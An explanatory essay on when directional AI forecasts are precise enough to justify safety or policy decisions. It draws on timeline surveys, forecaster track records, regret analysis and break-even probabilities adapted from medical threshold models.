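# When a directional AI forecast is enough to justify a safety or policy decision

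## Directional forecasts and the decisions that use them

A directional forecast is a prediction of which way a quantity will move, or which of two things is larger, but not by how much. "AI will be much more capable within a few years" is a directional forecast. Many people who study AI accept some version of it but disagree, sometimes by decades, about the date. Anyone who has to set policy or run a company using such a forecast must work out whether the missing number matters to the decision.

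Two decisions show how much this can vary. A government is considering whether to hire people who can test AI models for dangerous abilities. A legislature wants to place legal duties on the developers of large models, and must set the amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) at which those duties begin. Both have the same forecast, with the same dispute about the date.

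The decision to hire testers hardly depends on when very capable AI systems will arrive. Testers are useful whether that happens in 2030 or 2050, though in the later case the government will have paid some salaries earlier than it needed to. Britain chose to hire them in November 2023, when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before release, and with drawing technical staff into government on lower pay than companies offer. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies without having to settle the arrival date first.

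The legislature is in a harder position because its statute needs a specific number. Suppose it is choosing between thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Legislators may all agree that models become more dangerous as they grow, but they can't choose between the two figures on that basis alone. If the threshold is too low, the duty will burden developers whose models pose little danger, and if it is too high, some dangerous models will be exempt.

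### From a sign to a full distribution

The least precise forecasts give only a direction, such as up or down, or sooner or later. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, give an example from computer security. We may know that advanced AI can help with certain cyber tasks but be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe cyberattacks will become across an economy.

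An order ranks two or more quantities. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a large survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Neither year is very reliable, since changing how a question is framed can shift the answers by ten to 15 years. But the two medians are 69 years apart, so a shift of that size would not change their order.

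A bound limits a forecast on one side. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave one in February 2025 when he said that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". The philosopher Toby Ord quotes him in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay.

An interval forecast gives a lower and an upper bound, usually with a probability that the true value lies between them. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert gave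 a 25 percent chance of it by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, which implies a 50 percent chance that the date falls between those years.

A full distribution spreads probability over every possibility. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for expecting powerful AI soon, publishes his distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's essay divides it by American presidential term, giving 28 percent to the current term, 35 percent to the next, 13 percent to the one after that, and 24 percent to everything later.

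Anyone with a distribution can derive an interval, a bound or a sign from it, but deriving a distribution from any of these requires more information. A more specific claim also has more ways of being wrong. Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift toward earlier dates as a signal of "High" robustness and predictions of particular years as "Low", where robustness means consistency across independent methods, not accuracy. Forecasters can also get the direction right and the amount badly wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

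### Why a single year misleads

A point forecast such as "2031" leaves out most of the information in the distribution it summarizes. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Forethought presents it, peaks in 2028, yet he gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord points out that if Kokotajlo said only "four years", almost everyone would hear "between three and five". They would miss the one in ten chance he gave to the coming year and the one in ten he gave to dates more than 25 years away.

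Planning around the single most likely period has the same fault. A government that prepared only for the next presidential term, the most likely period in Kokotajlo's distribution, would be preparing for something he gave a 35 percent chance of happening.

Point forecasts also change, sometimes quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group revised its forecasts again in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A ministry that had built its plans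 around the single year 2030 would have had to replace them, while one that had planned around the whole of Kokotajlo's earlier distribution would have needed only to change the weights, since 2027 was already inside his range.

### Expected value, timelines and thresholds

The expected value of an option is its average result, with each possible result weighted by its probability. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, and option a is worth v(a, i) when that outcome occurs, then

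EV(a) = p₁·v(a, 1) + p₂·v(a, 2) + … and so on through all the outcomes.

Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. Suppose a warning system would save 100 lives in an eruption. Its expected benefit is then 0.2 × 100, or 20 lives. If the mayor carries on as before because the experts also find "no eruption" credible, the mayor is ignoring that benefit. Ord thinks many government ministers would treat uncertainty about AI the same way, as permission to believe whichever date suits them.

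A forecast supplies only part of what a decision requires. As Sarma and colleagues observe, a 20 percent chance of some event tells a decision-maker little about whether a given policy would change that chance. The decision also depends on values. A government official and a venture capitalist can accept identical probabilities and still choose differently because they weigh security against innovation differently. Sometimes nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé call this "uncertainty", as opposed to "risk", and argue that governments still have to decide. Decision-makers in that position can still ask which probabilities would change their choice.

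People in the field use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over when AI reaches a stated level of capability. What a timeline means depends on that level and on any conditions attached. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 2050 as the median year for AGI, on the condition that the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The same experts gave that condition a median probability of 80 percent, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5) than 50. That figure is rough, because medians from two separate questions do not strictly multiply, but "experts say 2050" is still a misleading summary. *Timelines to what?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a different target, the time when people will make the most important decisions about AI, and also treats it as a distribution rather than a deadline.

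Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is an imperfect guide to what the model can do, because a model needs more than compute to be capable. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy applies. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or stop. According to Sarma and colleagues, the reasoning behind capability thresholds is that a model able to help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if it is not on sale.

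Whoever picks a compute threshold has to predict how much danger comes with a given amount of compute. But a company can adopt a capability threshold without predicting when a model will reach it. The company can write down its response now and carry it out when tests show that a model has reached the threshold. It does need people who can run those tests, which is one more reason the hiring decision is the same under so many forecasts.

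### Whether, how much, and when

Disputes about AI policy often conflate whether to act, how much to do, and when to do it. A forecast that gives only the direction of a change may be enough to decide whether to act, but useless for deciding how much to do or when.

Kokotajlo discussed his forecasts with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on a podcast that Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published in November. They disagreed about the chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research until the resulting systems are more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance of this before 2029 at around 20 percent, Kokotajlo at more than 50. Both thought that either figure was high enough for society to need a serious plan, so on whether to prepare, the gap between them made no difference. It mattered more for timing. Erdil thinks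 it is too early to pause AI development, while Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. (They also differ on how well future AI systems are likely to treat people, so the date does not explain the whole disagreement.)

Directional arguments most often overreach when they are used to decide how much to do. Advocates of early preparation say that being caught unready would do more harm than preparing too soon. That may well be true, and it supports doing something, but it doesn't establish how much. Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, this asymmetry can justify almost any level of precautionary spending, because people can defend every additional dollar by citing a vivid enough catastrophe. They also point to downsides of precaution that are easy to overlook, such as compliance rules that favor large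 incumbents and research that nobody pursues. To choose between a budget of 500 million dollars and one of 50 million, a finance ministry needs some estimate of how much harm the extra money would prevent.

The opposite mistake is to decide against acting because the date is uncertain. Ord replies that the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, when only the bluntest responses will be left. This argument is persuasive for measures that take years to build, but much less so for measures that a government can adopt in a week once it sees the need. When to act depends on how long a measure takes to prepare as well as on the forecast. Sarma and colleagues want governments to adjust labor policy in response to observed job losses, but they add that retraining programs and unemployment systems take years to legislate, so these have to be set up before the losses appear.

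The value of some choices depends almost entirely on when transformative AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of outreach to high school and college students, which is worth much less if transformative AI arrives in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045, because the students need time to become useful. A funder who learns only that AI is coming sooner than expected can conclude that such outreach has lost value, but not whether it is still worth funding.

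### When a forecast is precise enough

A forecast is precise enough for a decision when the same option is best at every value consistent with the forecast, or when the wrong choice would be only slightly worse than the best one.

To apply it, write down the options, then the values that the forecast fails to rule out, and find the best option at each of those values. If one option wins throughout, a better forecast could not change the choice. If the winner varies, pick a candidate and calculate how much worse it does, at each value, than the best option there. In symbols, where V(a, x) is the worth of option a when the true value is x, the shortfall is

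R(a, x) = maxᵦ V(b, x) − V(a, x),

with the maximum taken over all the options b. Decision theorists call this quantity regret. If the largest regret across the open values is small compared with what is at stake, the forecast will do.

A directional forecast is enough to justify hiring model testers, at least on plausible assumptions about cost. A government does better with testers than without them whether the arrival date is 2030, 2040 or 2050. If the true date is very late, it loses a few years of salaries, partly offset by what the staff learn in the meantime. A directional forecast is not enough to choose between thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations if it leaves open that danger begins at either level, because either choice could be wrong and the error could be serious.

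Whether a directional forecast is enough depends on the options being considered. The same forecast may be enough to decide whether to hire testers, but not whether to hire 50 or 500. The options also determine how much a three-year difference in timing matters. Sarma and colleagues describe the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 as "a distinction of limited operational consequence", which is fair for a government building up expertise. But the difference can be decisive when the choice is whether to pause or substantially slow development now. Lifland and colleagues think the arrival of automated AI researchers in 2027 makes doing so urgent, because companies are not on track to make such systems safe.

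It is harder to decide which values a forecast leaves open. Hardly any forecast rules a value out completely. Amodei's bound includes the word "almost", and an 80 percent interval leaves a one in five chance that the true value falls outside it. Almost no decision will pass the first half of the test if the analyst counts every conceivable value, but counting only the likely ones can mean overlooking a small chance of catastrophe, as the mayor did. It is sensible to include an unlikely value whenever the loss it would bring is large enough to affect the expected value. When a full distribution is available, the analyst can calculate expected values directly and apply the test to the distributions that informed people disagree about, such as Erdil's and Kokotajlo's.

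Passing the test also does not make an option sufficient. Hiring testers may be worthwhile on every timeline and still be far too little if the systems arrive next year. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not mature in time on the shortest credible timelines. *Enough about AI timelines*, an April 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urged readers to choose work that is valuable on any timeline and to spend less effort debating dates. One commenter agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but strongly disagreed that "we already know" what we need, and thought that narrower error bars would be incredibly useful. The post is right about decisions that pass the test, but narrower error bars would help with the others, as the commenter argued.

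## How reliable AI forecasts are about direction and about dates

Counting correct calls is a poor way to judge a directional forecaster. If a series rises in nine years out of ten, someone who predicts "up" every year will be right 90 percent of the time while knowing only that the series usually rises.

The economists Roy Henriksson and Robert Merton proposed a stricter test in 1981, for fund managers who claimed to know when shares would beat safe bonds. It uses two hit rates: the share of actual rises that the forecaster called in advance, and the share of actual falls. The forecasts show skill only if

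hit rate when the quantity rises + hit rate when it falls > 1.

The forecaster who always says "up" catches every rise and no falls, so the sum is 1 + 0 = 1, and the forecaster fails. Someone who says "up" at random 70 percent of the time also fails, because 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. A forecaster who catches 80 percent of the rises and 60 percent of the falls passes with a sum of 1.4, although overall accuracy is only 78 percent (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6). This forecaster is wrong more often than the one who always says "up", but the warnings are useful because the chance of a fall after a "down" call is 25 percent instead of the usual 10.

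We can't apply this test to the most common directional forecast about AI, that the best systems will be more capable next year, because the record score on a fixed exam can't fall. To measure forecasters' skill, we need questions that could go either way, such as whether progress will beat its past trend, or whether a result will come in above or below what most people expected. We also need many cases. If a series has fallen only five times, one lucky guess raises the hit rate for falls by 20 percentage points.

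### What RAND counts as a reliable signal

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence about when AGI will arrive. The ratings measure consistency, not accuracy, so the sources behind a "High" rating could all be wrong.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | High | Compute alone does not make a model capable |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
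| Timelines moving earlier | High | Definitions vary, and the people asked are not a neutral sample |
| Scaling laws (steady gains from more compute and data) | Medium | The pattern may break if methods change |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the answer a lot |
| Economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast businesses will adopt AI |

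Two of the three "High" signals, compute and investment, measure what companies have already done. Only the third, the movement of timelines, is about forecasts, and the evidence for it comes from several methods. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2060. In a survey a year later, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues, it was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between the two surveys. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and score predictions, the median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which compares available computing power with estimates of the brain's, originally gave a median of around 2050 and gives around 2030 with newer data.

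The methods give the same direction, but their dates are 17 years apart. Metaculus's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others, which probably explains part of the 14-year gap between its date and the survey's.

We have good reason to trust the shift more than the dates. The effect of a survey question's wording is about as large as the 13-year shift. But the two surveys asked similar questions, so any bias from the wording should affect both medians and largely cancel when we subtract one from the other. A change in who answered would not cancel. Sarma and colleagues also mention that, in a small set of historical predictions, people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked. That habit would make the dates move later as the years pass, so it cannot explain why they have moved earlier.

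Forecast dates won't necessarily keep moving earlier. If a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2035 but expects to give 50 percent in a year, the forecaster already believes 50 percent and should say so. A long run of revisions toward earlier dates is evidence that the old forecasts were too late, but it isn't a reason to move today's forecast by the same amount again, since today's forecasters know about those revisions too.

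### Forecasts checked against results

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some specialists and others "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions.

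Both groups had expected AI to improve but greatly underestimated how fast. On four tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given the results AI systems later achieved an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the specialists had given them 24.6 percent. One of the four tests was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal performance in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3 percent.

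The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so their forecasts don't show that experts always underestimate technology. The specialists' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount.

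The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. The institute notes that the rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. Even so, much of people's accuracy about direction may come from the persistence of trends.

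Later results on AI show the same lag. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a difficult programming test to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. Todd reviewed the past 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. He thinks someone would have done fairly well by assuming that anything these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

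The errors look smaller and more mixed when people forecast only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in one survey was about right on two tests, in mathematics and AI research engineering, fairly close on two more, and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. On one of the fairly close tests, which involved fixing real software bugs, forecasters expected 88 percent and the best system reached 81. Their forecast of AI companies' revenue was only about half the actual figure. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they overestimated public attention to AI.

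Some forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it did. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The tournament participants had expected too little progress and Kokotajlo and colleagues too much, but both groups had expected AI to advance, so a forecast of direction alone would not have shown the difference between them.

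A forecaster can also be right about which of two quantities is larger but badly wrong about the ratio. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives an example. Its author had expected that, when results were easy to check, AI systems would manage programming tasks about four times as long as those in a standard set of tests. The ratio turned out to be nearer 20, and the author thinks it could be well over 100.

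### Forecasters who moved their dates both ways

In late 2025, some prominent forecasters gave later dates than before. Sarma and colleagues mention Daniel Kokotajlo, whose estimate moved from about 2027 to about 2030, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called AGI "a decade away".

Kokotajlo's revision was probably smaller than it looks. In a note added to the scenario in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later. The 2030 figure was a median, so comparing it with 2027 exaggerates the revision. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead tried to correct this impression in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which traced a gradual change.

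The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In the group's April update, Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding moved more than a year earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly further in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They felt "somewhat more confident" because they had found better ways to estimate when AI would automate coding. Kokotajlo now gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

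Less than three months later, on November 10, Lifland and colleagues all expected that milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. New evidence suggested that AI had already sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. The chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of their August model.

Sarma and colleagues, writing before these later revisions, saw the move toward later dates as a healthy sign that forecasters respond to evidence, but thought it small beside the longer shift toward earlier ones. Kokotajlo's forecast of 2030 was still decades earlier than the medians of 2050 or later that were common five years before, and Karpathy's estimate of a decade was shorter than most expert surveys of the 2010s had implied. Sarma and colleagues were right about the longer shift, and the November revision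 strengthens their case. But someone who had read the late-2025 revisions as a sign of where forecasts were heading would have been wrong within months. Forecasts have moved dependably toward earlier dates over five years, but the direction of change in one quarter has been almost no help in predicting the next.

### Whether progress has run above trend

The evidence that surprised the forecasters came from an 11-week study of progress at Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. This is a good test of directional forecasting because progress could have been faster or slower than its trend.

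METR used an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, it got factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

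Those figures are all above 1, so the claim that progress sped up at Anthropic is fairly secure, but the size of the speed-up is not. If the old rate was 15 points a year, a gain of 30 points would take about 22 months at 1.1 times that rate and about eight months at 2.9 times. The directional finding also has limits, since it concerns one company and the public version omits METR's evidence that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change.

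Getting from this finding to a date of 2027 depends on the size of the speedup. METR offered an explicit guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the extra speed. Eighty percent of an extra 0.9 is 0.72, which is consistent with the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. If METR's estimate had been 1.1 instead of 1.9, the same arithmetic would have given 1.08, too small to cause much alarm. Even with the factor of 1.7, Lifland and colleagues get different dates from different methods. When they keep only the runs of their model that match that factor, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. When they extend the trend in how much AI companies' staff say AI speeds up their work, they get mid-2028.

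METR's finding also counts against the forecast revisions of late 2025. The acceleration began in about October, around when some of the best-known forecasters were publishing later dates. One turning point is too few to calculate a hit rate, but a skilled directional forecaster would need to catch events like this.

Other commentators accept the direction but doubt the conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the move toward shorter timelines "directionally correct" but thought some people were going too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates greatly change the dates. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied the automation of AI research, which doesn't settle whether AI that excels at research would soon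 excel at everything else. People with long timelines often think it would not, because progress elsewhere requires data from outside AI, and faster AI research shouldn't change their minds about that.

### Why agreement can mislead

Many forecasters moved their dates earlier within a couple of weeks of METR's report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes how many people the report influenced, and Lifland and colleagues name it as the biggest single reason for their own revision. Revisions prompted by the same report do not independently confirm it.

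Statisticians have a way to express this. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, then averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 1.8. Adding more people barely helps, since at that correlation even a thousand forecasters are worth less than two independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation for AGI forecasts, because there are no outcomes from which to calculate it.

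Sarma and colleagues accept that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. They also accept that the companies that spend the most on AI tend to predict the earliest dates, and may be spending partly out of fear of falling behind. They reply that surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute are different methods, and that all of them have moved in the same direction. This is reasonable up to a point, since compute is a physical quantity that enthusiasm alone can't inflate. But the people who answer surveys and trade in prediction markets also read about compute trends, so the methods overlap. Sarma and colleagues also cite in support an "independent European policy assessment", which they describe as reviewing the same evidence, but this assessment, RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, came from their own organisation.

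Changing definitions can also hide real disagreement or make compatible forecasts seem to conflict. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because one is predicting what AI can do and the other how much businesses will use it. If forecasters adopt an easier definition, their dates will move earlier even if no one has become more optimistic. Sarma and colleagues answer that dates have moved earlier under several definitions, including both used in the researcher surveys. This is their strongest reply because it compares forecasts made under the same definition.

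A deeper objection, which is harder to answer, is that AGI may not be a single point that anyone can approach, because AI abilities are uneven. A system that beats people in 80 percent of fields could be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields remain. Sarma and colleagues reply that AGI is still a coherent target if it means performing every task at the level of a human expert, and they recommend tracking several abilities separately. For a decision-maker, this means asking which ability is improving, since AI may be advancing in programming but not in the ability that matters to the decision.

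Forecasts can change what they predict. An early date attracts money and talent, which may bring AI sooner, while an alarming forecast may persuade governments or companies to slow down. Sarma and colleagues see some benefit in this and compare it with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry turned that observation into a shared plan, which helped companies coordinate investment and helped the prediction come true.

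Even a simple forecast of "sooner" is harder to score when it is conditional. Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they argue urgently for such a slowdown. If companies do slow down and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong, because no one can observe what would have happened without the slowdown.

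## The break-even probability for acting

Before paying for a precaution, a government has to judge whether the harm is likely enough to justify the cost. Analysts can calculate the precaution's break-even probability, above which acting has a better expected result than not acting, before they consult any forecast of the risk. Forecasters then only have to judge whether the risk is above or below that probability, so the government may not need to know exactly how likely the harm is.

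The rule comes from medicine. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked it out for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient before they can be sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, meaning how much better off that patient is with the treatment than without it. Let H be the net harm of treating someone who does not have it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an average gain of pB and an average loss of (1 − p)H. Treating is the better choice when

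pB > (1 − p)H,

and rearranging this gives

p > H / (H + B).

If a treatment would help a sick patient as much as it would hurt a healthy one, the break-even probability is 50 percent. It is much lower for safe and effective treatments. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for doctors, it may be less than 10 percent for antibiotics against pneumonia.

A threshold also implies a judgment about how much worse one mistake is than the other. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a 5 percent threshold means leaving the disease untreated would be 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily (0.95 / 0.05 = 19).

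### Applying the rule to a safety measure

For a safety measure, the usual starting point is three other quantities: the cost of the measure (C), the loss if the harm occurs (L), and the share of that loss the measure would prevent (e). If the harm was never going to happen, the government has wasted the cost, so H = C. If the harm does happen, the measure saves eL but the government has still paid for it, so B = eL − C. Putting these into the rule gives

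H / (H + B) = C / (C + eL − C) = C / (eL).

The break-even probability is the cost of the measure, C, divided by the loss it would prevent, eL. If C is larger than eL, the ratio is above 100 percent, and the measure is not worth taking even if the harm is certain.

In a hypothetical example, a government is considering an AI safety measure that costs $2 billion (C). The harm it targets would cost $100 billion (L), and the measure would prevent 20 percent of that (e). The break-even probability is therefore 2 / (0.2 × 100), or 10 percent.

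| Probability of the harm | Expected loss prevented | Net gain from acting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 10 percent | $2 billion | 0 |
| 15 percent | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| 60 percent | $12 billion | $10 billion |

Suppose the experts' estimates range from 15 to 60 percent. All of them should still recommend the measure, because even the lowest estimate is above the break-even probability. The government can act without finding out who is right, and for this choice a bound of "at least 15 percent" is as useful as an exact figure.

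Now suppose the estimates range from 5 to 15 percent. They are much closer together, but some of the experts should recommend the measure and others should not. Here the government does need a better forecast, or some other reason to choose.

A forecast that the risk is rising is enough to justify acting only if the risk was already at 10 percent or more. If it started at 2 percent, it could double twice, to 8 percent, and still be too low.

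Many public estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, are single numbers, but some are one-sided bounds. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Harford also describes a project whose AI forecasters give less than a 5 percent chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050. If a measure's break-even probability is 7 percent, Hubinger's bound supports acting and the project's bound supports not acting. If it is 1 percent, Hubinger's bound still supports acting, but the project's bound no longer counts against it, because the chance could be above 1 percent.

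Harford doubts that trading such numbers is a good way to start serious conversations about AI. The numbers also don't include what a measure costs or how well it works.

### When nobody knows how well the measure works

Suppose the measure in the invented example might prevent anywhere from 10 to 40 percent of the loss. The break-even probability rises to 20 percent at the low end of that range and falls to 5 percent at the high end.

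How well the measure works can matter more than the dispute about the risk. If it prevents only 10 percent of the loss, none of the experts who range from 5 to 15 percent should recommend it. If it prevents 40 percent, the expert at 5 percent would be indifferent and the rest should recommend it. Learning how well the measure works would therefore settle what to do even if they never agreed about the risk. The experts who range from 15 to 60 percent would disagree about a measure that prevents only 10 percent of the loss, because an expert at 15 percent should oppose it and one at 60 percent should recommend it.

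When e is uncertain, the analyst should average e, not the break-even probabilities. If e is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, its average is 0.25 and the break-even probability is 8 percent. Averaging the two break-even probabilities, 20 and 5 percent, would give 12.5 percent, which is too high. The average should also reflect how well the measure works in cases where the harm is real. A safety test that works on today's models but fails on the dangerous ones has a low e.

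The same calculation can also give the minimum effectiveness a measure needs at a given probability of harm. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, extended the medical rule to treatments that sometimes fail, and also asked how likely a treatment must be to succeed, given the probability of illness. For the invented measure, this minimum is C / (pL). An expert who puts the risk at 15 percent should want the measure to prevent at least 13 percent of the loss, while one who puts it at 60 percent should accept as little as 3 percent.

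Effectiveness has a similar influence in economic models of AI risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, with the danger arriving in ten years. It also assumes that at most half of this risk is preventable, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the preventable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year. If the chance of extinction is 0.5 percent instead, the figure falls to 8.3 percent. If the chance stays at 1 percent but a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the preventable risk, it falls to 7.2 percent.

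Jones then ran 10 million simulations with a range of values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best choice was to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year in 65 percent of them and nothing in 33 percent. Most of the simulations that favored spending nothing combined low risk with ineffective spending. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not probabilities that spending is justified.

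Growiec and Prettner (2025) go further in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that even at the very low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, and they call current underinvestment in safety "colossal". But their calculation compares a risky future with one in which a good outcome is certain, so it effectively assumes that the spending removes all the risk. The result is little help in valuing a research program that might remove a twentieth of that risk.

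### Acting, waiting or testing first

Doctors often have a third choice, running a test before deciding. For this case, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaces the single break-even probability with two. If the probability of disease is below the lower "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would leave the disease too unlikely to treat. If it is above the higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would leave the disease likely enough to treat. The test is worth doing only when the probability is between the two thresholds.

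Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas that include the cost of the test. If the test catches a share Se of sick patients and clears a share Sp of healthy ones, and its cost or harm is t, then

testing threshold = [(1 − Sp)H + t] / [(1 − Sp)H + Se·B]

test-treatment threshold = [Sp·H − t] / [Sp·H + (1 − Se)B].

Suppose an unnecessary treatment does 1 unit of harm and a necessary one does 9 units of good. Without a test, the break-even probability of disease is 10 percent. A harmless test that is right 90 percent of the time, for sick and healthy patients alike, is worth using when the probability of disease is between 1.2 and 50 percent. If the test does 0.1 units of harm, the range narrows to between 2.4 and 44 percent. If it does enough harm, it is not worth using at any probability.

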